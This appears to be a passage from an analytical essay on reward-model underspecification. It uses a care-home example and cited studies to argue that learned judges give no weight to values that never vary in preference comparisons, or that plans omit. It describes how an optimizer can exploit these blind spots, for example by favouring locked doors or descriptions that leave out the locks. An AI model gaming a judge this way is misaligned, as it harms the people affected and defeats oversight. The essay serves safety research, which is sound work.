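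In the care home, too, a constant feature might affect how much the other features matter. Perhaps raters give safety a weight of 5 only because residents are free, and would care less about a further reduction in falls if it meant locking residents in. Comparisons between open homes measure the weight of safety only in open homes, but a judge that uses a simple weighted sum applies the same weight to locked ones.

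Language-model judges have no single number that stands for freedom. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* also cautions that classical results about the model do not apply directly when one neural network has to score every prompt and response. But the cancellation doesn't depend on the score being a weighted sum. If a quantity is the same for both options in every training comparison, adding it to any judge's score produces another judge that fits the training data exactly as well, no matter how large the quantity is outside those comparisons.

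### How much the comparisons can reveal

In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out what one can learn about weights from a set of comparisons. Their system infers how much a user cares about various measures of quality from the user's choices between pairs of outputs, then builds a model to match. For each pair, it lists the differences between the outputs on every measure. Two sets of weights predict the same choices if and only if they give the same weighted total for every list.

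The number of comparisons therefore matters less than their variety. For summaries of radiology reports, the system uses 29 measures whose weights must add up to 1, which leaves 28 independent ways the weights can vary. Ten comparisons can give direct evidence about at most ten of these. A thousand comparisons might do no better if the summaries being compared always differ in the same few ways.

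Even unlimited data can leave a reward partly undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) considers a learner that sees noisy comparisons between all possible courses of action in an environment. These comparisons can't rule out a family of adjustments to the reward that never change which behaviour is best, and they don't determine the reward in situations that no course of action can reach. Neither causes trouble while the environment stays the same, but the rewards of unreachable situations start to matter if the agent later works in an environment where it can reach them. Real comparisons also leave out most of the situations that people could reach, so much more of the reward is undetermined in practice.

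A reward term that cancels in every comparison can also directly change which behaviour is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves this for tasks that end on success or failure. A cleaning robot that loses 1 point for every minute it works and gains 10 for finishing should finish quickly. If the robot also gets 2 points for every minute, each minute of work earns a net 1 point, and the robot earns more by never finishing. A rater who compares two five-minute clips would make the same choices under either reward, because the change adds 10 points to each clip. If the clips show only a single step, the comparisons also cannot reveal how much people discount later rewards.

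Pukdee and colleagues measure the missing information with a quantity they call connectivity. For each pair of score functions the judge could learn, they divide how much the two disagree on the training comparisons by how much they disagree on the test options. Connectivity is the lowest of these ratios, and the bound on the judge's error grows in proportion to 1 ÷ connectivity.

For two care-home judges that differ only in their weight on freedom, the ratio is the share of training comparisons in which freedom differs, divided by the variance of freedom among the test plans. If half of the test plans are locked, the variance is 0.25. If freedom also differs in one training comparison out of 1,000, the ratio is 0.001 ÷ 0.25 = 0.004, and the bound on the error is at least 250 times as large as it would be with a connectivity of 1. If freedom never differs in training, connectivity is zero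 and there is no bound. But if none of the test plans is locked, the two judges agree about all of them and the missing weight causes no errors.

Pukdee and colleagues also calculated connectivity for real data. They trained simple scoring layers on top of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 10,000 comparisons from one of four public datasets, and tested them on comparisons from a fifth, the general-purpose dataset UltraFeedback. Two safety-focused datasets had low connectivity to the test, at 0.85 and 3.3 ten-thousandths, and the judges trained on them were about 74–75% accurate. The other two had connectivity of 9 and 15 ten-thousandths and gave accuracies of 82% and 78%. Higher connectivity did not always mean higher accuracy, because accuracy also depends on how far apart the scores of good and bad answers are. Another reward model (a judge trained to supply the reward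 for reinforcement learning) provided the correct answers for the test, so the experiment could not detect a variable which that model ignores.

### Features that always move together

A feature can vary in every comparison and still have a weight that the data can't identify. Suppose safety and company both improve with more night staff, and always rise and fall together in ordinary plans. One plan has 0.8 of each and another has 0.6 of each, so the difference between their scores is 0.2 × (weight on safety + weight on company). If raters prefer the first plan with probability 0.73, the two weights must add up to 5, but the data don't show how to divide the 5 between them.

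The division of weight between safety and company matters when the optimizer finds a plan that raises one and lowers the other. For example, replacing night staff with floor sensors might raise safety to 0.95 and reduce company to 0.3.

| Weight on safety | Weight on company | Score of the night-staff plan | Score of the sensor plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
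| 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

A judge in the top row gives company no weight, although its past recommendations would suggest otherwise. Someone searching the data for features that raters seem to prefer would notice company, but not the open doors.

Ordinary examples can also lead a judge to give weight to something that nobody values. If safer plans also tend to be longer, the data cannot show whether raters like safety or length. An optimizer could then raise the score of a dangerous plan by adding pages to it.

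### What fills the gap

When several judges fit the data equally well, training still produces one of them. Skalse and colleagues note that if a learned reward is used where very different situations can be reached, it will depend mostly on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others. The bias affecting the weight on freedom might come from that weight's starting value, a penalty on large weights or a preference for simple rules.

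Training never changes the weight of a feature that always cancels, so a weight that starts at 0 stays at 0. If it starts at a random value of 0.3, it stays at 0.3, which is still too low to keep the doors open. A language-model judge usually starts with what the language model learned from text, which may include a good deal about freedom.

Many developers add a penalty that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, to stop the judge from fitting chance patterns in the data. The comparisons keep pushing the weight on safety back up, but not the weight on freedom. If the penalty removes 0.1% of the weight at each step, a starting weight of 10 falls below 0.75 after about 2,600 steps. A lighter penalty or a shorter training run would leave more of it. The penalty can erase any weight that the comparisons don't push back up, even a useful one.

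When features move together, a penalty on the squares of the weights favours dividing the weight equally, because 2.5² + 2.5² is 12.5 while 5² + 0² is 25. This would give company a substantial weight, but the division depends on how strongly each feature registers. Suppose the judge records company on a scale a tenth as large, so company moves by 0.02 whenever safety moves by 0.2. The penalty is now smallest when the weights are 4.95 on safety and 0.495 on company. Company then accounts for only 1% of the difference between ordinary plans, and the sensor plan wins. A neural network may similarly rely on whichever feature is easiest to read from the text, such as a stated number of falls, and hardly use one that requires interpretation.

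A preference for simple rules has much the same effect on freedom. The rule "Choose the safer plan" fits every training comparison between open homes, so adding "unless it locks people in" makes the rule more complex without improving the fit.

A variable can have a weight even when the examples provide no evidence about it. Shen and colleagues start by assuming that all 29 measures matter equally, then use comparisons to adjust the weights. Their final estimate averages all the weights that remain plausible, so it is positive for every measure, including any that never varied. This looks valuable, since even a tenth of the right weight limited the loss in the budget example. But the system can only do this for measures that someone has listed. If all 29 concern the quality of summaries, patients' privacy will still get no weight.

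Researchers are still studying how training a deep neural network selects among solutions that fit equally well. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) lists the implicit preferences of training algorithms among the central questions of deep learning theory, and warns that results about very wide networks may not explain how real networks learn their features. The calculations for weighted sums show what can happen in a judge, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

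### Why ordinary plans vary so little

Every care home has breathable air, so no comparison can reveal how much raters value it. Laws and customs fix many other features within a country. If all the plans come from places where homes are not allowed to open residents' letters, privacy of correspondence will be constant in the data.

Other features are constant because people, like the owner of the Outcome Pump, rarely consider the plans they would rank lowest. Yudkowsky illustrated this with biologists who argued that natural selection for small populations would lead animals to restrain their own breeding. When experimenters imposed such selection in the laboratory, the animals ate the young, especially young females. It is obvious in hindsight that cannibals would leave more offspring under those conditions, but the biologists had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves.

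This habit removes evidence about what people care about most. A planner may well propose beige curtains that residents would dislike, but is much less likely to propose locking residents in, and will almost never propose sedating them all day. So the comparisons will contain many examples of mildly unpopular choices and few or none of terrible ones. Only its score or its own training would keep a strong optimizer from proposing the terrible ones.

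If one plan in 10,000 locks the doors, as before, and the company pairs plans at random, the two plans will differ in freedom in only about 2 of 10,000 comparisons.

Even two informative comparisons are far better than none. Suppose each pairs an open home with an equally safe locked one, the raters choose the open home both times, and training subtracts half the square of the weight from its objective as a penalty. The best weight on freedom is then about 0.67, slightly too low to offset the safety advantage of the locked home with safety 0.95. Three such comparisons would raise the weight to 0.88, which is enough to offset that advantage but not that of a locked home with perfect safety. The judge can therefore learn something from very rare variation, but the size of the weight depends as much on the penalty as on what people value.

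The way developers produce comparisons for language models often narrows the variation further. Both answers commonly come from the same model responding to the same prompt, so they tend to share its habits. In some datasets, someone creates the better answer by editing the worse one. Pukdee and colleagues mention this practice as a reason the Bradley–Terry model may not describe the data correctly. Everything the editor leaves alone is also identical in both answers, so it cancels out when they are compared.

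### Constant because trivial or constant because protected

Suppose every plan in the company's files has white light switches as well as unlocked doors, though nobody would mind black switches. Both features cancel in every comparison, so the comparisons provide no basis for giving either one a weight in the fitted judge. A feature may be constant because nobody cares enough to vary it or because everyone cares too much to risk changing it.

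A formula from Pukdee and colleagues makes the ambiguity concrete. If the winning and losing answers to a prompt are drawn independently of each other, the score that the Bradley–Terry model recovers for an answer is

r = log(frequency among winners ÷ frequency among losers)

A locked home and a home with black light switches both appear in neither set, so the ratio for each is 0 ÷ 0. The formula gives neither home a score, so the score has to come from the judge's inductive bias.

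People never proposed a locked home, which gives some information that comparisons between proposed plans do not use. Door locks are cheap, and locking the doors would have raised safety by 0.15, worth 0.75 points. If planners knew this and left the doors open anyway, they must have valued freedom at more than 0.75 points. No similar argument applies to the switches, because changing their colour would have gained nothing. Some methods for finding missing variables use this kind of evidence.

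The results of Skalse and colleagues support the distinction for a learner that observes someone behaving optimally. The reward can be anything in situations the person could not have reached. In situations the person could have reached but avoided, it can still vary greatly, but it can't be so high that going there would have been better. The person's behavior doesn't show how bad the avoided situation is, so freedom might be worth 0.8 or 800.

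The argument also requires the planners to have considered the option and rejected it, but Yudkowsky's point is that they often never think of it. If they didn't, the absence of locked homes may reflect an aversion strong enough to keep the idea from occurring to them, or just a lack of imagination. The planners might also have been obeying a law they disagreed with. And their choices reveal their own values, which may differ from the residents'.

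The usual training objective discards this evidence because it takes each pair of plans as given and models only which one the rater chose. Pukdee and colleagues contrast it with an objective that models the whole process, including which options appear together. Such a model would at least reflect the absence of locked homes, but it would still need some assumption about why they are missing.

### Reward models that agree on the test and disagree elsewhere

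In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They found examples in image recognition, language processing and medicine, often by changing only the random numbers used in training. For instance, models that graded eye disease equally well on ordinary test images performed differently on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

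*Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested whether the same holds for reward models. It compared 25 reward models, including groups that shared a random seed in pretraining, when a language model first learns from large amounts of text. All 25 had similar accuracy on data like their training data, but they diverged on other data. They also gave different scores to outputs produced by optimizing against one of them. Scores matched substantially less between models with different pretraining seeds than between models that shared one. The paper concludes that the preference annotations do not fully determine the reward once optimization has changed the kind of output being scored.

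The effect of the pretraining seed shows that differences from before the preference training survived it, as the starting weight does in the care-home example. But the experiment measured disagreement between scores and did not identify which features caused it, so it cannot show that any of the models ignored something people value. Random errors in weights that the data determine only loosely would also produce disagreement.

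A judge's design can also affect how it scores unfamiliar answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared explicit reward models, which add a layer that outputs a score, with implicit ones, which derive the score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words of an answer. Both kinds started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learned from the same comparisons in UltraFeedback, but the implicit models did worse when the wording changed and as well or better when the subject changed.

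In 2026, *Preference learning in shades of gray* summarized this line of research by saying that high accuracy on familiar comparisons does not necessarily lead to robust alignment. It added that combining several reward models helps but leaves blind spots that an optimizer can exploit. In the care home case, for example, if 25 judges all start with no weight on freedom and learn only from open homes, they will all keep that weight at zero and unanimously choose the locked home.

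## What a language model knows and what its judgment uses

The care-home judge gave freedom no weight because that weight started near zero and the comparisons never changed it. A real language-model judge may start with a quite different weight. Before developers show it any preference comparisons, the underlying model has learned from a huge amount of text, including prison memoirs, inquiries into abusive institutions, histories of famines and novels about dystopias. Much of this text shows that people hate being locked in. The strongest objection to applying Russell's argument to language-model judges is that freedom may have plenty of weight even if it is the same on both sides of every preference comparison, because it varied a great deal in the text.

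### How pretraining could supply the weight

Cancellation strengthens the objection, because comparisons between open homes can't teach a judge to stop valuing freedom either. If pretraining gives freedom enough weight and no penalty reduces that weight, the judge will still prefer the open home. The objection is even stronger for a judge that developers only prompt, because all of its weights come from the model's earlier training.

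A judge can also take freedom into account without giving it a weight of its own. Suppose the pretrained model contains an internal estimate of how good people would find a plan, equal to safety plus twice freedom. Two open homes offer the same freedom, so they differ in this estimate only as much as they differ in safety. A judge can therefore fit the raters' choices by putting a weight of 5 on either safety alone or the general estimate. The locked home wins by 4.75 to 4 if the weight is on safety, but loses by 4.75 to 14 if it is on the general estimate. If the general estimate is easier to read from the model's internal activity than the risk of falls, training will probably rely on it, and the judge will penalize locked doors even though no rater compared them with open ones.

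There is some evidence that language models contain shared machinery of this kind. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 14 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on 227 pairs of short phrases. The phrases in each pair differed in a moral standard, in another kind of norm such as prudence or etiquette, or in a descriptive quality. The researchers then located the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that changed each model's moral answers. With the word "morally" in the prompt, these heads accounted for the same share of the effect in moral pairs as in other normative pairs (a ratio of 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. If a judge's score draws on machinery like this, a weight it learned from comparisons about safety might carry over to freedom. But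 completing a short phrase is very different from scoring a care-home plan, and the models were small by current standards.

The objection's main weakness is that a model can contain information that its score doesn't use. Developers usually make a reward model by adding a scoring layer after pretraining, so only the comparisons train that layer. They favour any way of scoring that predicts the raters' choices, including one that uses safety alone. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much weight judges give, when preference training begins, to variables that don't vary in the comparisons. So the objection shows that judges can give these variables some weight, but not how often they do.

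### Absent, dormant and active variables

A variable that people value can be absent, dormant or active in a judge. It is absent if the model has no representation of it. A large model will represent most things that people commonly write about, but it may lack facts known only to a few people, such as which two residents can't stand each other. A variable is dormant if the model can discuss it when asked but ignores it when scoring, and active if it affects the score without any reminder.

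A consideration that a language model knows about but doesn't use in its judgment is easy to mistake for one it does use. For example, a model may write several thoughtful paragraphs about dignity when asked whether elderly people mind being locked in, yet give a plan that locks them in 84 out of 100 when asked for a safety-minded score.

Comparing two versions of a plan that differ only in whether residents can leave can show which state applies to freedom. Both versions must give the same accident figures. Otherwise, the judge might infer that locked doors prevent accidents and score the locked version higher for that reason. The judge scores each version twice, first with its usual prompt and then with one that also tells it to consider whether residents can leave. The table shows invented scores for the open version, followed by those for the locked one.

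| State of freedom | Usual prompt | Prompt that names freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 84, 84 | 84, 84 |
| Dormant | 84, 84 | 84, 51 |
| Active | 84, 58 | 84, 51 |

Only the scores with the usual prompt show whether an optimizer can sacrifice freedom without lowering its score, because the judge will use that prompt during the search. The optimizer can sacrifice an absent variable, which the model doesn't know, as easily as a dormant one, which the model knows but doesn't use in its judgment. A dormant variable is easier to repair, since one extra sentence in the prompt may be enough to activate it.

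The judge may give equal scores with both prompts because it missed that a keypad on the front door keeps residents in, or because it understood this and treated it as unimportant. Equal scores therefore don't prove that freedom is absent. Asking the judge directly whether residents can leave under the plan, and whether people would object if they couldn't, helps to separate these cases.

The scores also vary by chance. Suppose the gap between two matched versions typically varies by 8 points from pair to pair for reasons unrelated to freedom. A 5-point gap in a single pair could then easily be chance. Over 64 pairs, the uncertainty in the average gap falls to about 1 point, so an average gap of 5 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

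The judge should score the two versions separately. Comparing them side by side would draw attention to freedom, because it is the only difference between them, whereas in a real search the locked plan would differ from its rivals in dozens of ways. The wording matters for the same reason. "Residents are locked in" makes the moral problem easy to notice, while "exit keypads, codes held by staff" in a list of equipment does not. A judge might penalize the first wording but not the second, and an optimizer would then find the second.

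One could also ask the model whether the plan is ethical, without mentioning freedom. This prompt is useful, but the word "ethical" may itself affect the result. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits* also examined patterns of internal activity extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a second network. The patterns it found responded mostly to the word "morally" and much less to what the phrase was about.

A judge can mention freedom in its explanation and give the same score it would have given anyway, so reading the explanation is not enough to show that freedom affected the score. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarizes a related difficulty that Haas and colleagues (2026) call the facsimile problem. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. A model that imitates the form of moral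 reasoning without stable commitments behind it can pass a test of performance. Comparing scores for matched plans avoids part of the problem because it measures the variable's effect on the score, whatever the explanation contains.

Looking inside the model isn't enough to show which values its judgment uses, either. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) audited the internal units that became active on moral prompts and found that about 5% of the entries it kept had an ethics-related label. It warns against concluding that ethics plays a small part in the model's answers, because units with medical or legal labels may contribute much to the answer in a medical or legal dilemma. To find out whether a unit with an ethics label affects the verdict, researchers have to alter or disable the unit and see whether the verdict changes. An internal search for freedom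 could therefore show that the variable is present, but researchers would need an intervention or a matched pair to tell whether it is dormant or active.

### Barnett's argument and the replies

A well-known dispute about AI alignment is over what a language model's knowledge of human values proves. It had begun by October 2023, when Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should make researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, more optimistic about alignment.

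Barnett accepted that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to misunderstand human values. His argument was about value identification, MIRI's term for the problem of specifying a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones accurately enough to optimize safely. In 2016, Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". But Barnett pointed out that by 2023, people could ask GPT-4 ethical questions and usually get sensible answers. He expected that they could soon ask a more capable successor whether an outcome was good or bad, and use its answers as a "human value function" about as good as an ordinary person's judgment, which he considered adequate.

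He distinguished this from understanding alone, since an AI might understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 gives its verdicts openly, in a form that another program can use. Russell's argument applies directly to a program that uses a language model to rate outcomes and then searches for outcomes with higher ratings, because that program combines a judge with an optimizer.

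Barnett's essay also quotes an earlier answer from Soares. He recalled people arguing that an AI would easily learn about human values, perhaps from Wikipedia and some observation of humans, and that the hard part would be making it care. Yudkowsky made much the same distinction between what an AI can predict and what it wants in his May 2024 note on the Outcome Pump story. Other critics replied that a model can answer everyday moral questions well and still be a poor target for a powerful search.

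The disagreement about caring matters most for an AI that has goals of its own and could act against its instructions, and much less for a company that samples 100 plans and keeps the one with the highest score. The company programmed the sampler to select for the score, so the outcome depends on which variables affect the score and hardly at all on whether the language model cares about anyone. In a 2017 talk that Barnett cites, Soares treated learning the right objective and connecting the maximizer to it as separate tasks. He illustrated them with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room while filling a cauldron. The first difficulty, he said, was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

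Yudkowsky's distinction between an AI agent predicting what people value and valuing it still has a counterpart in a judge. A judge may be able to describe what people value without giving it weight in the score. Barnett has good evidence for the ability to describe values, since GPT-4's answers show that freedom, health, honesty and many other values are present in such models. But GPT-4 gave most of those answers to people who had already raised the moral question, so they don't show which values the model would use if someone asked only for a score. Barnett's own definition of value identification also required a function that is safe to optimize, which is a stricter standard than sensible answers to the questions people ordinarily ask.

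When Barnett restated his case a year later, he put more weight on behaviour. He wrote that language models usually do what their users mean and don't pursue a literal instruction to a destructive extreme. This is a fair point about an assistant that writes a care-home plan itself, since it would probably never propose locking everyone in. But in a search, the judge scores plans it didn't write, so its good sense protects residents only if it makes the judge score harmful plans lower.

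Yudkowsky's original essay claimed that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", but it left room for optimism. It added that a genie with all of your criteria of judgment would be safe, and that you could simply tell it to do what you should wish for. A language model may well contain most of those criteria, and experiments can test whether it uses them when it scores a plan.

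### Do models notice moral features on their own?

No published study seems to have run the matched-plan test on a judge's scores for plans. The nearest evidence comes from studies of moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out what matters morally in a situation. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared six language models with members of the public. The models and the human participants first listed the morally relevant features of 12 scenarios from published research, and 590 other people judged which of two responses had identified them better. For each scenario, the researchers used the best of the four to six human responses they had collected.

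They then repeated the experiment with 12 new scenarios, removing morally loaded language and surrounding the relevant details with irrelevant ones. The table gives Bradley–Terry scores for identifying relevant features, with the public's responses fixed at zero. A dash means no statistically significant difference from the public.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | – |
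| o1 | +0.24 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 Chat | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

No model did significantly worse than the public on the published scenarios, but three did on the new ones. The differences were moderate. Based on the scores, assessors would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list to the public's about 53% of the time on the published scenarios and 41% on the new ones. The second experiment also included professional philosophers, who did no better than the public.

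Kilov and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to what they call pre-highlighting. People who write moral scenarios leave out irrelevant details, use verbs like "steal" and "lie", and end with an explicit dilemma, so they have already pointed out much of what matters morally. An optimizer's plan would come without this help. But the new scenarios also could not have been in the models' training data, whereas the published ones might have been, so part of the drop may come from lost familiarity. The results are also far from precise, since each experiment used only 12 scenarios, mostly about personal relationships.

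All six models are also now old. In 2026, several of the same researchers tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reached a more favourable conclusion (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*). They built MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 moral cases, and added noise in the form of an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details, or an old chat on another subject. They asked each model to list every morally relevant feature with and without the noise, then measured how similar the two lists were in meaning.

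Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the models. For comparison, lists for unrelated cases had average similarities of 0.57 to 0.69. A much weaker model, with half a billion parameters, fell to about that level under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect failure. The noise often changed how many features the newer models listed, but apparently not the general content.

General content is too coarse a test for an ignored variable, though, because the measure finds the closest match for each feature and averages the results. Suppose a model lists ten features without noise, and nine have matches of 0.87 in the noisy list. If the tenth has disappeared and its closest match is only 0.61, the average is still 0.84, which would count as stable even if the missing feature was that residents couldn't leave. According to the paper, stability is necessary but not sufficient,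 since a model that always produced the same generic list would score perfectly. The cases were also easier in one respect than the new scenarios of 2025, because the researchers had deliberately selected those with the clearest moral vocabulary, and the noise left the original moral content in place.

Both studies told the models to look for moral features, so they can show that a model is able to identify a variable when prompted, but a judge has to use it unprompted. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) provides a better comparison. It uses MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote rubrics of 10 to 30 criteria each. In the original benchmark, models write an open-ended analysis of a dilemma, and an automated judge checks it against the philosophers' criteria. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write a rubric, and checked how much of the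 philosophers' rubric it captured. The table gives the percentages for 100 dilemmas.

| Model | Captured when writing a rubric | Met in an open-ended analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The difference between the columns seems to measure dormant considerations, which the model can list when asked but otherwise leaves out. Zhu and Lazar offer a less worrying interpretation. A good analysis organizes the considerations that matter and doesn't need to list them all, so an omission doesn't show that the model failed to weigh something. They also blame the philosophers' wording. They found that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general, and that rewriting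 them raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, about as much as the gap of 12 to 20 points for the three frontier models.

The gaps for the smaller models range from 25 to 33 points, so wording is less likely to explain all of them. Llama 3.1 8B has the largest gap, and researchers often build reward models on language models of about this size, as Pukdee and colleagues did in their connectivity experiment. A small model may be able to name nearly as many considerations as a frontier model but use far fewer of them when nobody asks for a list.

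Language models leave out some considerations even when asked for a full rubric. Zhu and Lazar examined the 100 dilemmas in which philosophers seemed most likely to have thought of something that models had missed. Across 11 models, they counted 2,542 considerations that appeared only in the human rubrics, an average of 2.3 per dilemma for each model. The models' rubrics contained more than twice as many considerations that the philosophers had omitted.

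A model's verdict can also change while the features it lists as relevant stay the same. Zhu and Lazar cite an experiment by Shaw and colleagues (2026) in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. MORPH-1K took its emotional stories from that experiment, yet the features its models listed remained similar. The two studies differ in their cases and measures, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it holds up, developers will learn more about a judge's scores by changing one feature of a plan and having the judge score it again than by asking the judge what matters in the plan.

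## Which variables are most likely to be missing

Developers can check whether a judge ignores a feature of a plan by changing that feature and having the judge score the plan again, but people value too many things to test them all. The online article *complexity of value* reprints the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake. It has 18 groups of entries, from life and health to self-expression, adventure and good reputation. Five kinds of variable seem especially likely to have no effect on a judge's score, though the evidence ranges from direct measurements to thought experiments.

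### Conditions that every ordinary case shares

The classic example is novelty. Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* describes a mind that lacks only boredom and so replays one perfect experience forever. He claims that the future would lose nearly all its worth if it lost any one of several such values, though people could do without some others. Novelty is easy to overlook because ordinary lives always contain some. Visitors, weather, illness and moods make each day different without anyone planning it, so a rater who compares two care-home plans never has to decide how much variety is worth.

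An optimizer has little reason to supply novelty beyond what helps it find better options. Yudkowsky argues that most optimizers would explore only as much as is efficient and then repeat the best option found so far. By contrast, people want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, according to *In Praise of Boredom*, though evolution may have given them this taste to make them explore.

Suppose a language-model judge scores a care home's activities one afternoon at a time, giving music 9 points, gardening 8 and an outing 8. Over 30 days, music every afternoon earns 270 points and an even rotation earns 250, so the optimizer schedules 30 afternoons of music. If residents get 4 points less from any activity they also did the day before, the music programme is worth only 9 + 29 × 5 = 154, while the rotation is still worth 250. Each score is correct for an afternoon considered alone, but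 the total leaves out the loss from repetition because the judge doesn't compare one afternoon with the next.

A judge that reads the whole month's programme would probably object to its monotony. Prisoners and factory workers have written a lot about monotony, so a language model has surely learned that people dislike it. I am more worried about conditions that hold in nearly every life anyone has written about, happy or miserable, such as having companions with minds of their own.

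People may also be satisfied when important values have been lost. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that even if there were abundance for all and everyone alive today got most of what they want for themselves, the future could fall far short of what humanity might have achieved.

A judge provably cannot learn the value of a condition from comparisons that all share it, because that value cancels out of each comparison. The claim that language-model judges actually ignore novelty, or any other universal background condition, is a conjecture that nobody seems to have tested.

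### What a plan's description leaves out

A judge can give freedom its full weight and still approve a home with locked doors if the plan doesn't mention the locks. It will probably assume that residents can come and go as usual, as it did when a plan called the locked doors a "managed entrance". An optimizer that samples descriptions with and without the locks will keep one that leaves them out, even though nothing in the system was trying to deceive anyone.

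Language models are bad at noticing omissions. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asked what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model averaged 71% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed items and false ones. The researchers also asked three of the models to find lines inserted into poems and code. These models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code, but their scores dropped by an average of 56.9% when they had to find omissions instead.

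Fu and colleagues suspect that models overlook missing text because of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates parts of a text to each other. A gap contains nothing to attend to. When they put a placeholder wherever a line was missing, performance rose by 35.7% on average. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which matters because a dangerous plan may leave out only one thing.

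Those models are from 2025, and the task was not judging. A closer test comes from medicine, where AI programs now listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. Some copies omitted a fact, such as a drug allergy, and others added or altered something. Judges read the consultation transcript and assessed each note. The table shows how often they rated the flawed note below the clean one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

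| What the judge checked and how it answered | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, yes or no | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Accuracy and completeness, score from 0 to 10 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| The same, combining eight scores | 0.939 | 0.634 |

Telling the judge to look for omissions helped only a little. In practice, a judge has no error-free version of the note to compare with. When the judge design in the bottom row read notes one at a time, it flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the perfect ones. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, although they missed most of both.

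The judges in the table answered without reasoning first, and all used one family of models. Two of the designs showed the same imbalance with a model from another family. Detection improved when the judge could reason first and was prompted to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Even then, it flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the clean ones.

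Language models have difficulty listing what ought to be there. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models judged whether a given item belonged to a set with how well they wrote out the whole set. On word lists with simple rules, such as "contains a double letter", F1 for judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77 as the models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters. F1 for listing was lower, rising from 0.26 to 0.48. Models reviewing a finished list were also six to seven times as likely to detect a wrongly included item as a missing one, which they had to think of without seeing it on the page.

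Reasoning cut GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01 when a simple rule defined the set. No simple rule defines everything a care plan should protect. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning helped one model but not another with writing tests for computer code, a task that also lacks such a rule.

Developers could instead tell the judge how to interpret omissions, for instance to treat any protection that a plan doesn't mention as absent. *ClosureBench* (2026) tested whether models can follow rules of this kind. Even when told that a record was complete, so that anything missing from it was false, models tended to answer "unknown". Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this ability, because a system that interpreted absence the same way under every rule would have scored 70% while failing every question whose answer depended on the rule.

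The evidence is stronger here than for any of the other four kinds of variable. Researchers have shown the weakness in poems, code and clinical notes. Extending this to scores for plans is an extrapolation, but I think it's fairly safe, because a plan is harder to check than a clinical note. There is no transcript to compare the plan with, so the judge has to determine what a complete plan would contain.

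### Interests of those who seldom write or give ratings

Animals and people not yet born can't write anything or rate an AI's answers. Some care home residents with advanced dementia can't either, so relatives and managers rate care plans on their behalf. If a plan saves money in ways that only these residents would notice, the ratings may not reflect the effect on them.

The judge is likely to ignore interests that writers seldom defend. Being unable to write or give ratings doesn't by itself put a group's interests at risk. Babies can do neither, but adults write a great deal about harm to babies and almost always condemn it.

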